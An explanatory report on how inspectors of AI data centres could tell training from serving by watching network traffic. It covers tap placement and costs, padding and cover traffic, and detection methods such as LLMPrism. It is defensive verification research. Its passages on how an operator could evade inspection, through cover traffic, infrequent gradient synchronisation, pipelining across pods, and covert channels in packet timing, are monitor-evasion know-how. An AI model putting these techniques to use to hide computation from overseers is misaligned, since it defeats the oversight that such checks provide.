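# Traffic padding and cover traffic: can AI training be made to look like AI serving on the network?

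## Training, serving and padding: what an inspector has to tell apart

Traffic padding adds dummy data to a network connection so that an observer who sees only the size and timing of messages cannot work out what they contain. Cover traffic is made up of whole messages sent only for an observer to see. Engineers devised both to protect privacy on the web and on anonymity networks. The operator of an AI data centre could use them to hide the training of a large model behind traffic that resembles the everyday use of a finished one.

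Training is the computation that produces an AI model. Serving, also called inference, is running a finished model to answer requests. The same chips can do both, sometimes within a day. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek used all its servers for these models to answer user requests during the day and moved some to research and training at night.

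Suppose states or companies agree to limit large training runs, because those runs produce the more capable and possibly more dangerous models, but let serving continue. At each large site, an operator runs the data centre and declares what its chips do, and an inspector checks the declaration. (Technical papers mostly call them the prover and the verifier.) The operator will not hand over its models or its users' messages, but the inspector can still watch the network and judge from the volume, timing and route of the traffic whether the site is serving or training.

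In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) used the problem of distinguishing training from serving as one of three test cases for verification. They assumed that the cheat would be a state with ample resources, and doubted that power readings and similar outside measurements could tell the two apart if such a state were trying to hide its training. They had more hope for a limit on the data entering and leaving a group of chips, set high enough for the text of answers but too low for the exchanges that training needs. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) listed network taps, which copy or record the data on a link, among six layers of verification. They warned that many of the technologies involved did not yet exist or had not yet faced a serious stress test. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster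 I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a design for recording everything that passes between a data centre and the outside world.

No agreement of this kind is in force. In November 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The United States and China have agreed to a dialogue on AI, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The safety pact that American AI executives made with President Trump in September is voluntary, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

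Arms inspectors have faced a similar problem. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a hypothetical US–Chinese agreement under which each side declares its largest training runs in advance, and compares it with the test-ban talks of 1963. Seismologists could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year, the United States wanted seven, and that year's treaty did not cover underground tests. The AI case is harder in one respect, because an operator can generate as much serving-like traffic as its links will carry, while nobody could stage an earthquake to hide a test.

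### How training spreads over many chips

A language model is a very large set of numbers, its parameters. Training adjusts them by repeating one step many times. The chips run a batch of text through the model, which predicts each next token (the unit of text a model reads or writes, about four characters of English). They measure the error, then work backwards through the model to calculate how changing each parameter would change the error. This backward pass produces the gradients, in effect a list of corrections with one entry per parameter. The chips apply the corrections and start the next step. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual batch at one to ten million tokens.

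A large model does not fit on one chip. A hundred billion parameters at two bytes each fill 200 gigabytes, and training takes four to ten times as much memory as the parameters alone, while a current chip has tens or at most a few hundred gigabytes. Even with enough memory, one chip would take years to train the model. Engineers therefore divide the work among many chips, and each way of dividing it puts different data on the network. Avesani and colleagues calculate the amounts of data for a small model of 128 million parameters on eight chips.

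In *data parallelism* every chip holds a full copy of the model and processes different text. The copies arrive at different gradients, so before each update they have to combine them, or they would drift apart into different models. This exchange is gradient synchronisation. A common method arranges the chips in a ring. Each chip cuts its gradients into as many pieces as there are chips and passes pieces to its neighbour, which adds its own values and passes the sums on; a second circuit then carries the finished totals to everyone. If the gradients occupy *M* bytes and *p* chips take part, each chip sends

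2 × (*p* − 1) / *p* × *M* bytes per step.

For the small model, *M* is 256 megabytes, and each of the eight chips sends 448 megabytes. With more chips, the amount each one sends approaches 2*M*, so it depends far more on the size of the model than on the size of the cluster.

*Pipeline parallelism* gives each chip a consecutive run of the model's layers. Each chip sends its intermediate results, called activations, to the next chip. In the small model, about 50 megabytes cross each boundary in the forward pass, and the same amount returns in the backward pass.

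*Tensor parallelism* splits the arithmetic inside every layer, and the chips merge partial results twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. Each merge again involves about 50 megabytes, but in the forward pass one happens every 1.5 milliseconds. Engineers usually keep these chips within one server or another group connected by very fast links, and let the pipeline and data-parallel exchanges travel further. Large runs combine all three methods, which produces rhythmic bursts of traffic.

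### How a finished model answers requests

Serving has two phases, described in *Simulate Before You Scale* (2026). The chips first process the whole prompt in parallel (*prefill*), then generate the answer one token at a time (*decode*). During prefill, they store intermediate values for every token of the prompt in a key-value cache, which they read each time they generate a token. Prefill strains the chips' arithmetic and decode strains their memory, so large services often assign the phases to separate pools of machines and process many users' requests together.

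That separation creates internal traffic, because the pool that reads the prompt has to send the cache to the pool that writes the answer. *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* (2026) calls the overhead of this transfer non-negligible. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) gives a cache size of about 500 kilobytes per token for Llama-3.1-405B, a model with 405 billion parameters. At that size, a 20,000-token prompt that enters the building as about 80 kilobytes of English text produces a 10-gigabyte cache to send between the pools.

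Heavy traffic between machines is therefore no proof of training. Nor is tensor or pipeline parallelism, since a model too large for one chip needs several chips to answer a question as well. What plain serving lacks is the backward pass and gradient synchronisation. The parameters stay fixed, so two copies of a served model have nothing to reconcile and can answer their separate users without exchanging anything. Large, regular exchanges between groups of chips that each hold a whole copy are the best sign of training that the network offers. (Reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on answers it has just written, blurs the line and needs separate treatment.)

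### External and internal traffic

External traffic, such as prompts, answers and administrators' commands, passes between a data centre and the outside world. Internal traffic passes between machines in the building. Engineers call external traffic north-south and internal traffic east-west, though they draw the line in different places. Avesani and colleagues count the loading of training data from storage as north-south. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note by nacicankaya last updated in April 2026, counts traffic to and from storage inside the building as east-west. The wall of the building is the more useful boundary for an inspection, because everything the operator sends in or takes out has to cross it.

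Serving needs a steady flow of requests and answers in and out of the site. In a training run, nearly all the traffic runs between machines inside the site, and once the data are loaded, the run can go for long stretches with little external traffic. An inspector monitoring the site's external connections would therefore find a training site suspiciously quiet, unless the operator added cover traffic to and from the outside.

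### The reference site

The worked examples all use the same imaginary site, which has 400 identical units, or pods. Each unit is a group of chips joined by fast links, and the inspector treats it as a single object. A unit contains 32 servers, each with eight chips comparable to Nvidia's H100, so there are 256 chips per unit and 102,400 at the site.

Each unit can write about 385,000 tokens a second, a figure extrapolated from the serving rates DeepSeek published for the H800, a variant of the H100. In Appendix A of the note, nacicankaya assigns six of a unit's 32 servers to reading prompts and 26 to writing answers. DeepSeek reported about 14,800 output tokens a second per writing server, and 26 × 14,800 is 384,800. A service that streams its answers wraps every token in a small labelled message. In the note's example, the message containing the word "Hello" is 228 characters long. At a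 rounded 250 bytes per token, the unit sends 96 megabytes, or 0.77 gigabits, a second.

| | One unit | Whole site |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 256 | 102,400 |
| Output tokens per second | 385,000 | 154 million |
| External traffic when serving at full rate | 0.77 Gb/s | 308 Gb/s |

The weak point of the estimate is the split between servers that read prompts and servers that write output. nacicankaya took it from DeepSeek's deployment groups, which use four servers for reading and 18 for writing, but the whole fleet may be split differently. DeepSeek's daily totals suggest that it was. The *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* reports 168 billion output tokens in 24 hours from an average of 226.75 servers, readers and writers together, which is about 274,000 tokens a second for 32 servers. DeepSeek's users sent 3.6 tokens for each one they received, which kept many more servers busy with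 prompts. The estimate could just as well be too low. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 22,300 output tokens a second per server on H100s, and at that rate 26 servers would write 580,000. So 385,000 is a fair middle value for this hardware, but an inspector would have to measure the site's own model and users before relying on any such number.

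A forbidden training run could use only part of the site. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent model whose pretraining, the long first stage of training, used 6,144 GB300 chips for 21.9 days. GB300s are newer and faster than H100s. If one GB300 does the work of three H100s, the same run would occupy 72 of the site's 400 units for three weeks, and the other 328 could go on serving real users.

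### Padding, cover traffic and what they cost

The usual measure of the extra load from padding is bandwidth overhead, the amount of dummy data divided by the amount of real data. An operator that adds 10 gigabytes of dummy data to 40 gigabytes of real data has an overhead of 25%. An overhead of 100% doubles the traffic.

Padding hides the size or timing of real traffic. If a sender pads three encrypted replies of 180, 230 and 410 bytes to 512 bytes each, an observer sees three messages of equal size and cannot tell which reply is longest. The sender transmits 1,536 bytes to deliver 820, an overhead of 87%.

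Cover traffic changes the number of messages. Suppose a unit receives 1,000 genuine requests a minute and a program under the operator's control sends another 500, so the inspector counts 1,500. If the added requests and their replies have the same average size as the genuine ones, the overhead is 50%. For a unit with no genuine users, this ratio is undefined because there is no genuine traffic to divide by, so the overhead has to be measured as an absolute amount.

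Constant-rate shaping removes variation altogether by transmitting at one fixed rate and filling every gap with dummy data. Suppose a unit of the reference site sends 1 gigabit a second. When it serves at full rate, 0.77 gigabits are real and 0.23 are dummy, an overhead of 30%. If demand falls to 0.2 gigabits at night, the dummy data rises to 0.8 gigabits and the overhead to 400%, but the observer sees no change. If demand exceeds 1 gigabit, the excess has to wait, so users also face delays.

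Most of what researchers know about these techniques comes from website fingerprinting, the identification of web pages from encrypted traffic. In that setting the person who pads is an innocent user and the observer is the threat, whereas in an inspection the padder is the suspect. The suspect would need little bandwidth to fill the traffic at the wall with invented answers, because 0.77 gigabits a second per unit is a trivial load for data-centre equipment, though the padding may require other resources.

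Training is harder to disguise on the network inside the building, because padding can add traffic but cannot remove any. Suppose an operator trains a model of 100 billion parameters with one copy on each of the 400 units. The gradients take up 200 gigabytes, and by the ring formula every unit has to send about 400 gigabytes per step. At the unit's serving rate of 0.77 gigabits per second, that would take 69 minutes, whereas a step normally takes seconds. To hide the training, the operator would have to use a method that synchronises far less often, or keep the links between units so busy at all times that the exchange no longer stands out.

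## Choosing where to observe the network

Traffic that is obvious on one cable in a data centre can be absent from another, so an inspector has to decide where to attach taps before deciding what pattern to look for. The five possible locations, from the outermost inward, are the uplinks to the outside world, the network to storage, the links between pods, the optical links within a pod and the copper wiring within a rack. Taps further in reveal more of the computation, but they usually produce far more data and are harder to install.

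The most detailed cost estimates are in an April 2026 research note by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (published online under the name nacicankaya). Cankaya estimates that a 256-chip pod costs about $12 million, including its share of the building, so the reference site's 400 pods would cost $4.8 billion. The table applies the note's percentages to that total. The percentages cover only materials, not the guards and inspections that keep an operator from running a cable around the tap.

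| Observation point | What crosses it | What it misses | Share of site cost | Reference site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External uplinks | Prompts, answers, commands, files | All traffic between machines inside | Under 0.01% | Under $0.5 million |
| Storage network | Training data, models, saved copies of a run | Gradient synchronisation | 0.3–0.5% | $14–24 million |
| Links between pods | Gradient synchronisation across pods | Work that fits in one pod | About 0.2% | About $10 million |
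| Optical links within a pod | Exchanges between servers or racks | Exchanges inside a server or copper rack | Up to 1.5% | Up to $72 million |
| Copper links within a rack | Exchanges between the rack's chips | Work inside a single chip | No estimate | No estimate |

### How a tap copies traffic

A passive tap on an optical fibre is a piece of fused glass that diverts some of the light into a second fibre. It needs no power and cannot alter the data, but diverting a tenth of the light weakens the live signal by about half a decibel, and fast links can tolerate little loss. nacicankaya calculates that the single-mode fibre that usually joins pods can tolerate this. The cheaper multimode fibre common inside pods can lose at most 5% of its light, which is too little for a readable copy.

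Even on single-mode fibre, the margin is small. With a tenth of the light, a standard receiver on a 400-gigabit link could be anywhere from 0.3 decibels short to 2.7 decibels above what it needs, depending on the transmitter. The next generation of links will probably need an amplifier for the copied signal. Measurements from Meta's data centres show that some links already run on much weaker light than others, so taps across a whole site would make some of them fail. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* lists passive splitting at these speeds as an open question, which the hardware firm Amodo is studying.

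An active tap sits in the line, receives every packet and sends it on, so it can remove hidden signals as well as copy data. An operator might encode a message in the number of packets sent in each interval. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* analyzes a tap that holds packets for 10 milliseconds on a 100-gigabit link. About 625,000 small packets fit into each interval, so the number sent can carry up to 19 bits, or 1,900 bits a second. The order in which packets from different connections leave could carry far more, and the design fixes that order too. A delay of 10 milliseconds hardly matters to a user, who already waits 10 to 100 milliseconds for each token. It would be far too long between chips that exchange data every millisecond or two, so the proposals put active taps at the edge of the network and passive ones inside.

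Each packet contains content and headers, and the headers carry addresses, sequence numbers and other delivery information. Headers and packet sizes show how much data moved, when, and between which machines, but only the content shows what the data were. Since the operator will not hand over the content, the tap would record a hash of it, a short digital fingerprint that lets the inspector demand the original later. The tap should hash only the content, because network software fills some header fields with random values that nobody normally keeps. Keeping them would roughly triple the storage needed, according to nacicankaya.

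Encryption hides the content of network traffic but not its size or timing. An inspector can still check the content later if the operator stores the keys and produces them when challenged. This is harder with a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip whose keys even the operator cannot read. Nvidia is extending such protection to the links between its chips. Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and AMD's chips do not encrypt those links, so for now most internal traffic at leading AI sites is unencrypted.

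Both sides also have to trust the tap. *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, by Cankaya, points out that saboteurs can alter a chip during manufacture in ways that are nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope, and that nuclear arms-control researchers tried and failed for three decades to build electronics that both parties could trust. The proposed solution is to put a passive splitter on the tap's output. The operator then receives a copy of everything sent to the inspector, recomputes the hashes and confirms that nothing else has leaked.

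### The building's edge

The reference site's 400 pods each send out 0.77 gigabits a second, for a total of 308 gigabits a second, which would fit on one 400-gigabit link. The text of the answers, at four bytes per token, would account for only about 5 gigabits a second of this, and the rest is the wrapping around each token. Each pod's six prompt-reading servers together take in about 1.8 megabytes of text a second, a fiftieth of what the pod sends out.

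These figures assume text, full load and one token per message. A service that puts several tokens into each message would send much less. Images could raise the total, since nacicankaya found that a fast image generator on H100s produced about 300 times as much data per chip-hour as a language model. But that is still within the same order of magnitude as text once the text's wrapping is counted, especially after compression.

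The larger uncertainty is what else crosses the edge of a big AI site, such as software, backups or models on their way to another building. No public breakdown exists, and Cankaya calls this an open research question. The cost estimate therefore allows for a hundred times the calculated traffic, or 30.8 terabits a second for the reference site. For every 400 gigabits a second, the estimate includes two transceivers (modules that convert between light and electrical signals) at $450 each and one $5,000 FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. Seventy-seven such sets cost about $454,000, or 0.009% of the cost of the site. The Frankfurt stock exchange already uses 60 comparable devices to record and timestamp trading traffic.

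An edge tap captures the requests sent to the machines, including administrators' commands, and the responses. Traffic volume alone is weak evidence of training. The parameters of a 100-billion-parameter model take up 200 gigabytes, which is about five seconds of the reference site's outgoing traffic. A training set of ten trillion tokens, about 40 terabytes of text, equals some 16 hours of incoming prompts. An operator could bring in the data and send out the finished model without changing the daily totals much, so the inspector needs a record of the traffic's content as well as its volume. Even with that record, hidden computation can go on inside the site. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* presents its edge tap as a way to keep the results from leaving unnoticed, and leaves detecting the computation itself to other checks.

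The exact position of the tap matters too, and Cankaya's publications differ on it. In the April note, providers usually strip the users' encryption at relay points elsewhere, so traffic often reaches the building already readable. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O*, published in June, it arrives encrypted, and the tap sits behind an internal gateway that decrypts it. Practice probably varies, and an inspector would have to trace the path at each site. (Either way, the tap may record the address of a relay rather than that of the user.)

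An undeclared fibre out of the building would defeat all of this, because data could leave unobserved. Stray radio signals are a much smaller worry. The fastest leak that nacicankaya found in the research literature ran at about 1,000 bits a second over three metres, and at that speed those 200 gigabytes would take about 50 years to get out.

### The storage network

Chips load models and data from storage, and a training run regularly saves checkpoints, copies of the half-trained model from which the run can restart after a failure. A tap on the storage network can therefore show which models the chips load, which data they read and what they write back. Loading a model looks the same whether the chips then serve it or train it, but steady reading of text and repeated writing of large new files are stronger signs of training. The tap misses gradient synchronisation and any extra work done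 with a declared model already in memory.

Keeping a full copy of this traffic would take at least as much storage as the site has, but recording a hash and a time for every transfer is feasible. The operator keeps the data until the inspector has checked it. Storage traffic comes in bursts, and documentation for DeepSeek's file system shows about 3 gigabytes a second on average and 40 at the peak. Several pods can therefore share one set of tap processors, as long as the operator does not saturate every link at once.

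For each pod, nacicankaya sizes the tap for 3 terabits a second, 12% of what the storage ports could carry. Processing costs $15,000 to $30,000 and optical receivers $20,000 to $30,000, together 0.3 to 0.5% of the pod's price. The estimate is a little low because it uses three to six FPGAs. At the edge calculation's rate of one for every 400 gigabits a second, the tap would need eight, which would raise the upper end to about 0.6%. A pod without any single-mode fibre on its storage network would need another $40,000 of new transceivers.

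### Links between pods

Ordinary training across pods has to send its gradients over these links, but recording all the traffic is no longer possible there. One pod's outward links can carry 204.8 terabits a second, counting both directions, which is more than a quarter of a million times the pod's traffic at the edge.

The note proposes monitoring every fibre but examining only a little of the data. Each of a pod's 256 outward fibres gets a passive splitter, which copies its signal, and an optical switch connects one randomly chosen copy at a time to a single processor, an FPGA. Leaving some fibres without a splitter would be cheaper, but the operator could then route training traffic over the unmonitored fibres. The whole arrangement costs about $25,000 per pod, including $10,000 to $15,000 for the switch and $5,000 for the FPGA.

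The note assumes a sampling rate of 0.01%, equivalent to watching one fibre for a twentieth of the time. Gradient exchanges are large enough that this still captures a lot of data. In the earlier example of a 100-billion-parameter model with one copy per pod, each pod sends about 400 gigabytes per training step, and the sampler would catch 40 megabytes of that on average. Training methods that synchronise less often give the samplers fewer chances, but there may still be enough. For example, a forbidden run might occupy 72 pods and exchange gradients in one short burst over all their fibres. If each sampler is independently open 5% of the time, the chance that all 72 miss the burst is 0.95 to the power of 72, or 2.5%. The chance of missing two bursts is about 0.06%. Using fewer fibres would not help the operator much, because the exchange would take correspondingly longer.

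An inspector who captures a few megabytes of traffic can't tell from the numbers alone whether they are gradients or part of a key-value cache. nacicankaya therefore proposes that the operator's software label each transfer with its job, type of data and training step. The inspector could then check the captured fragment against its label by repeating part of the computation. If a site declares only serving, with each pod answering users independently, the operator would have to explain any heavy traffic between pods, whatever its label.

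Supply may be a tighter limit than price. At one optical switch per pod, the reference site would need 400 switches. Covering the world's stock, which nacicankaya takes to be roughly 15 million H100-equivalents, would require about 58,600. Manufacturers made around 10,000 switches in 2023, and the note's forecast for 2029 is just over 50,000.

### Inside the pod and the rack

A tap between pods is useless against a training run that fits inside one pod, so its usefulness depends heavily on pod size. The Beam pretraining run took about 134,600 chip-days on GB300s. At the earlier ratio of three H100s to one GB300, one pod of the reference site would need more than four years to repeat it. Google's TPU pods can contain over 9,000 chips. If each chip matched a GB300, a single pod would finish the run in about 15 days without sending any gradients past the tap.

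Taps inside the pod, between its two layers of switches, would close part of this gap. They would pick up pipeline exchanges and cache transfers that pass from one group of servers to another, and nacicankaya considers this the lowest practical level for most sites. Where the fibre is multimode, both it and its transceivers have to be replaced. This adds about 0.1% to the cost of a site if the buyer specifies the right parts at the start and about 1% as a later refit. TPU pods are harder to tap because their fibres carry light of the same wavelength in both directions, and the extra optics this requires use up most of the signal strength that a splitter would need.

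Copper links are harder to tap, because no passive device can split an electrical signal at these speeds. Nvidia's NVL72 uses copper cables to join 72 chips in one rack. One option is to change the rack's switch chips so that they copy some of the data to a monitoring port, which only the manufacturer can do. The other is to insert a retimer, a chip that cleans up and resends the signal, and read the data there. Current retimers add about 60 nanoseconds at each hop and have no port for the copy, so their makers would have to add one. According to the note, which gives no price, either option would likely take at least a year to reach manufacturing. In their survey of verification methods, Baker and colleagues likewise found that the strongest kinds of network tap need redesigned hardware next to the chips.

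How much this matters depends on how large the copper racks become. The note describes an expected 576-chip version and suggests that it could pretrain one of today's leading models by itself. That would be slow. At the GB300's speed, 576 chips would need 234 days for the Beam run, or 78 days at three times that speed. Such a rack also might not use copper. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Building A Production-Ready Optically Connected Rack For AI Scale-Up*, an executive of Ayar Labs argues that copper cannot handle the speeds needed to connect 576 chips, though the company has an interest in this claim because it sells optical links. If the racks were optical, splitters might be possible again, but at those signal speeds the copy would almost certainly need amplifying.

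### What engineers have built

The parts exist, but no one has yet shown that a complete system works against a determined cheat. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* tested its packet handling in a Python simulation that ran at about 39 megabits a second, a twentieth of what one reference pod sends out. Speed is unlikely to be the obstacle, since earlier devices cited in the paper rewrote headers on 100-gigabit links. However, the arrangement by which two hostile parties check each other's processors remains untested.

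Amodo has gone further with hardware. Its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot, still in development, that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200s. According to *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, the firm has also built a prototype that caps the bandwidth of individual server trays rather than recording traffic. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* reports that Amodo's review of the field found that the algorithms have advanced well, but that physical security and assurance that taps are correctly installed are both "not on track". *Fides*, an open-source project, implements a hash-recording tap in software, which can be used to test the logic but not to answer the questions about faint light and hidden cables.

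Lucid Computing plans an 18-month trial on two servers with eight H100s each, running real workloads at a government-funded research institute. Its devices will record measurements of the network traffic without keeping the content, and the institute will attack the system following a test plan that Lucid does not see in advance. One target is to detect traffic above an approved threshold. The trial should produce better evidence on tampering than any paper design, but with only 16 chips it cannot show whether sampling works across hundreds of pods.

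### With only one or two taps

If time is short, the edge is the place to start, because the equipment is cheap and available and all prompts and answers have to pass through it. nacicankaya recommends monitoring storage next. Recording a hash of every transfer there looks feasible for less than 1% of the site's cost, and would show which models the chips load, which datasets they read and when they save checkpoints. Copper racks hide traffic between chips, so their growth makes taps at both the edge and storage more valuable.

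That order looks wrong for telling training from serving at a site like the reference one. An operator can send cover traffic past an edge tap at 0.77 gigabits a second per pod, and an inspector with a storage tap has to interpret patterns of reads and writes. Each pod is too small to train a leading model alone, and the links between pods carry the one exchange that padding cannot remove. Sampling those links also costs less than tapping storage, if the optics work as hoped. The argument reverses at a site with TPU pods or 576-chip racks, because a whole training run can stay inside one pod and its data and checkpoints are more likely to reveal it.

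A cheaper arrangement is possible if the operator declares that certain pods only serve. Cankaya suggests drawing the inspected boundary around each pod of a few hundred chips, so that the exchanges needed to run a large model stay inside and only monitored links lead out. The inspector would have the direct cables between those pods removed and tap each pod's remaining connection, at a rate an ordinary 10-gigabit network card can handle. Gradients would have to travel over the same link as the answers, and a 400-gigabyte exchange would take over an hour at the normal serving rate. The operator would lose some flexibility, because pods without those cables cannot switch to ordinary large-scale training at night the way DeepSeek's servers do.

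## Recognising training in the traffic between machines

In an ordinary training run, each chip exchanges data with the same few other chips throughout, because engineers decide how to divide the model before the run begins. The traffic pattern repeats at every step, and each step ends with a large exchange of gradients between copies of the model.

The repetition is easy to measure. *Supercharging Packet-level Network Simulation of Large Model Training via Memoization and Fast-Forwarding* (2026) reports a real run in which 256 chips trained an 18-billion-parameter model. Transfers competed for the same links 65,870 times, but in only 1,488 different patterns. The gradient exchange is also much larger than the rest of the traffic between servers. *MonkeyTree* (2026) puts data-parallel traffic at 7.5 times pipeline traffic for a Llama model and 29.4 times for a GPT model.

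### Finding training jobs in flow records

In *LLMPrism*, Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025) used these regularities to monitor a commercial training platform. Customers rent chips there without telling the provider how they have arranged their jobs, so the provider's engineers struggled to find out why jobs slowed down. LLMPrism works out the arrangement from flow records collected at the network switches. Each record gives a transfer's start time, duration, size, source, destination and route, but none of its content.

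LLMPrism first puts chips that exchange data in the same group. These groups aren't yet whole jobs, because tensor-parallel traffic usually stays inside a server and doesn't pass through the switches. The first chips of all the servers in a job might form one group and the second chips another. LLMPrism therefore also merges groups that occupy exactly the same set of servers.

LLMPrism next divides the traffic between each pair of chips into training steps. The gaps between transfers are short within a step and much longer between steps. After each transfer, a statistical method called Bayesian online change-point detection estimates the probability that a new step has begun, and LLMPrism marks a boundary when that probability passes 95%. If the gaps were 2, 3, 2 and then 4,000 milliseconds, the boundary would fall at the 4,000-millisecond gap.

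LLMPrism then uses flow sizes to separate pipeline traffic from data-parallel traffic. A pipeline pair repeatedly sends transfers of one size, while a gradient exchange usually breaks up into flows of several sizes. For each pair, LLMPrism counts the distinct sizes in each step and takes the most common count. It labels the pair "pipeline" if that count is one and "data-parallel" if it is higher. This mislabels some data-parallel pairs, so a final pass corrects them using the rule that if chip A synchronises gradients with B, and B with C, then A and C must belong to the same data-parallel group. The end of each burst of gradient traffic marks the end of a step, which gives a timeline for every chip.

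LLMPrism found 19 training jobs on a cluster of 2,880 chips from one minute of records, and the researchers checked these by hand with the teams running them. On five jobs of 1,024 chips each, whose arrangement the researchers knew, it labelled 100% of the communicating pairs correctly from one minute of records. Without the final pass, it labelled 96.00% correctly from one minute of records and 99.61% from ten. In a separate 1,024-chip job, the timeline it reconstructed differed by less than 0.3% from the one recorded by software on the machines.

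These results show that an outsider can analyse undisguised training from flow records alone. They don't show whether an outsider could detect disguised training, because nobody in the test was trying to hide it. Jiang and colleagues also didn't have to separate training from serving, since the cluster ran only training jobs. Their published algorithm would go wrong on a serving cluster, because it would treat any group of machines that exchange data as a training job. It has only two labels for their traffic, so it would label machines that sent each other messages of varying sizes as synchronising gradients.

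The method also relies on fuller records than an inspector might have. The cheap tap for links between pods, described earlier, monitors one of a pod's 256 outward fibres at a time, and the researchers did not test their method on such partial records.

### Gradients against tokens

The simplest way to tell training from serving is to count bytes. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* calculates the traffic for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. At two bytes each, its gradients fill 1.342 terabytes, and every copy of the model has to send and receive that much at each training step. If a step takes ten seconds, the average is 134 gigabytes a second in each direction. A serving node of 72 chips, handling 10,000 tokens a second per chip at two bytes per token, needs about 1.4 megabytes a second, so the gradients need roughly 93,000 times as much bandwidth.

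Scher and Thiergart made the same comparison for Llama 3.1 405B on pods of 128 chips and got a ratio of 1.5 million to one, with 131 gigabytes a second for gradients against 85 kilobytes a second for tokens. Most of the difference comes from the serving speed, which they put at about 310 tokens a second per chip. Llama uses all its parameters for every token, while DeepSeek's model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). Models of this kind narrow the gap between training and serving traffic because they can serve tokens much faster, though training them still means exchanging the full set of gradients.

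A service that streams its answers also sends far more than two bytes per token. With the wrapping assumed for the reference site, one pod sends 96 megabytes a second and the ratio falls to about 1,400, which is still very large.

An operator could avoid exchanging gradients between pods by giving each pod different layers of one very large model. The pods would form a pipeline and send each other activations. In Llama 3.1 405B, the activations for one token consist of 16,384 numbers, or about 33 kilobytes, and a similar amount returns in the backward pass. If the pods matched Llama's actual training speed of 2.6 million tokens a second, about 85 gigabytes a second would cross each boundary between pods in each direction. That volume would still reveal the run, but those links would not carry the end-of-step exchange that LLMPrism looks for.

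### Serving that spreads over many machines

These token counts cover only what enters and leaves a group of serving machines. Inside the group, genuine serving can produce more traffic than training does.

Many large models are now mixtures of experts. Each of their layers contains many small networks, the experts, and every token passes through only a few of them. Under expert parallelism, different chips hold different experts. At each layer, a token's intermediate values travel to the chips that hold its chosen experts, and the results travel back. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *Communicate the Change*, calculate the resulting traffic between servers as

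2 × *b* × *d* × *L* × *m* bytes per token,

where *b* is the number of bytes per value, *d* the number of values that represent a token, *L* the number of expert layers and *m* the number of other servers the token has to reach. For DeepSeek-V3 on four servers with eight chips each, 2 × 2 × 7,168 × 58 × 3 comes to about 5 megabytes. So a token that arrives as four characters of text can set off 5 megabytes of internal traffic, and a prompt of 131,072 tokens about 654 gigabytes. This is a maximum, because it assumes that every token visits all three other servers at every layer.

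LMSYS reported that each of its servers for reading prompts handled 52,300 tokens a second. Four such servers could therefore exchange up to 1.04 terabytes a second, nearly eight times the average gradient traffic calculated above. DeepSeek sends each outgoing value as one byte instead of two, which would lower that rate by a quarter. The two-node experiment in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* is little help here, because its models fitted on one or two chips.

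Measurements on smaller systems confirm that the traffic is heavy. *SigmaTrace* (Baydamirli and Unat, 2026) recorded the traffic between four servers, with 16 H200 chips in total, while DeepSeek-V3 answered 200 chat requests. The setup split each expert across several chips instead of giving each chip whole experts, but tokens still had to travel between servers at every layer. The busiest connection carried 15.9 gigabytes in one direction, 2.15 times the average. That implies about 89 gigabytes in total, or 0.44 gigabytes per request, excluding model loading.

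One server sent 2.13 times as much traffic as another, which the researchers attributed to an uneven load of tokens. In ordinary data-parallel training, each copy of the model sends about the same amount, so an imbalance like this may indicate serving, though the evidence is one run of one configuration.

Fixed partners are a poorer clue, because serving can have them too. Gupta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collective Communication Profiling of Modern-day Machine Learning Workloads*, logged DeepSeek V3 as it answered eight queries on 16 H100 chips. Only a few pairs of chips exchanged data, as in the team's training jobs. The chips combined partial results more than 600,000 times, so serving also repeats, with one pass through the model's layers for each round of new tokens. But the cycle is much shorter than in training. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* calculates a theoretical minimum of 14.76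 milliseconds per token on a 400-gigabit network, whereas a large training step takes seconds.

Serving also sends smaller messages than training. *Towards Training Private LLMs* (Huang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) gives 8 to 16 kibibytes for the values that chips exchange about one token in tensor-parallel serving. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) gives a few megabytes for a whole expert exchange, in which a chip handles many tokens at once. A gradient exchange in training can move hundreds of gigabytes. An inspector should put more weight on the total data moved than on message size, because software can split a large exchange into small messages without reducing the total.

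Even an accurate profile of honest serving will go out of date. Liu and colleagues cut the traffic between servers by 58% for one Qwen model by sending compressed changes from layer to layer instead of the full values. The model's average test score fell by 3.8 percentage points.

### Cached context

The key-value cache sent from prompt-reading machines to answer-writing machines is another large internal flow, and its size depends heavily on the model's design. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* gives a cache size of 70 kilobytes per token for DeepSeek-V3, about a seventh of the figure given earlier for Llama 3.1 405B.

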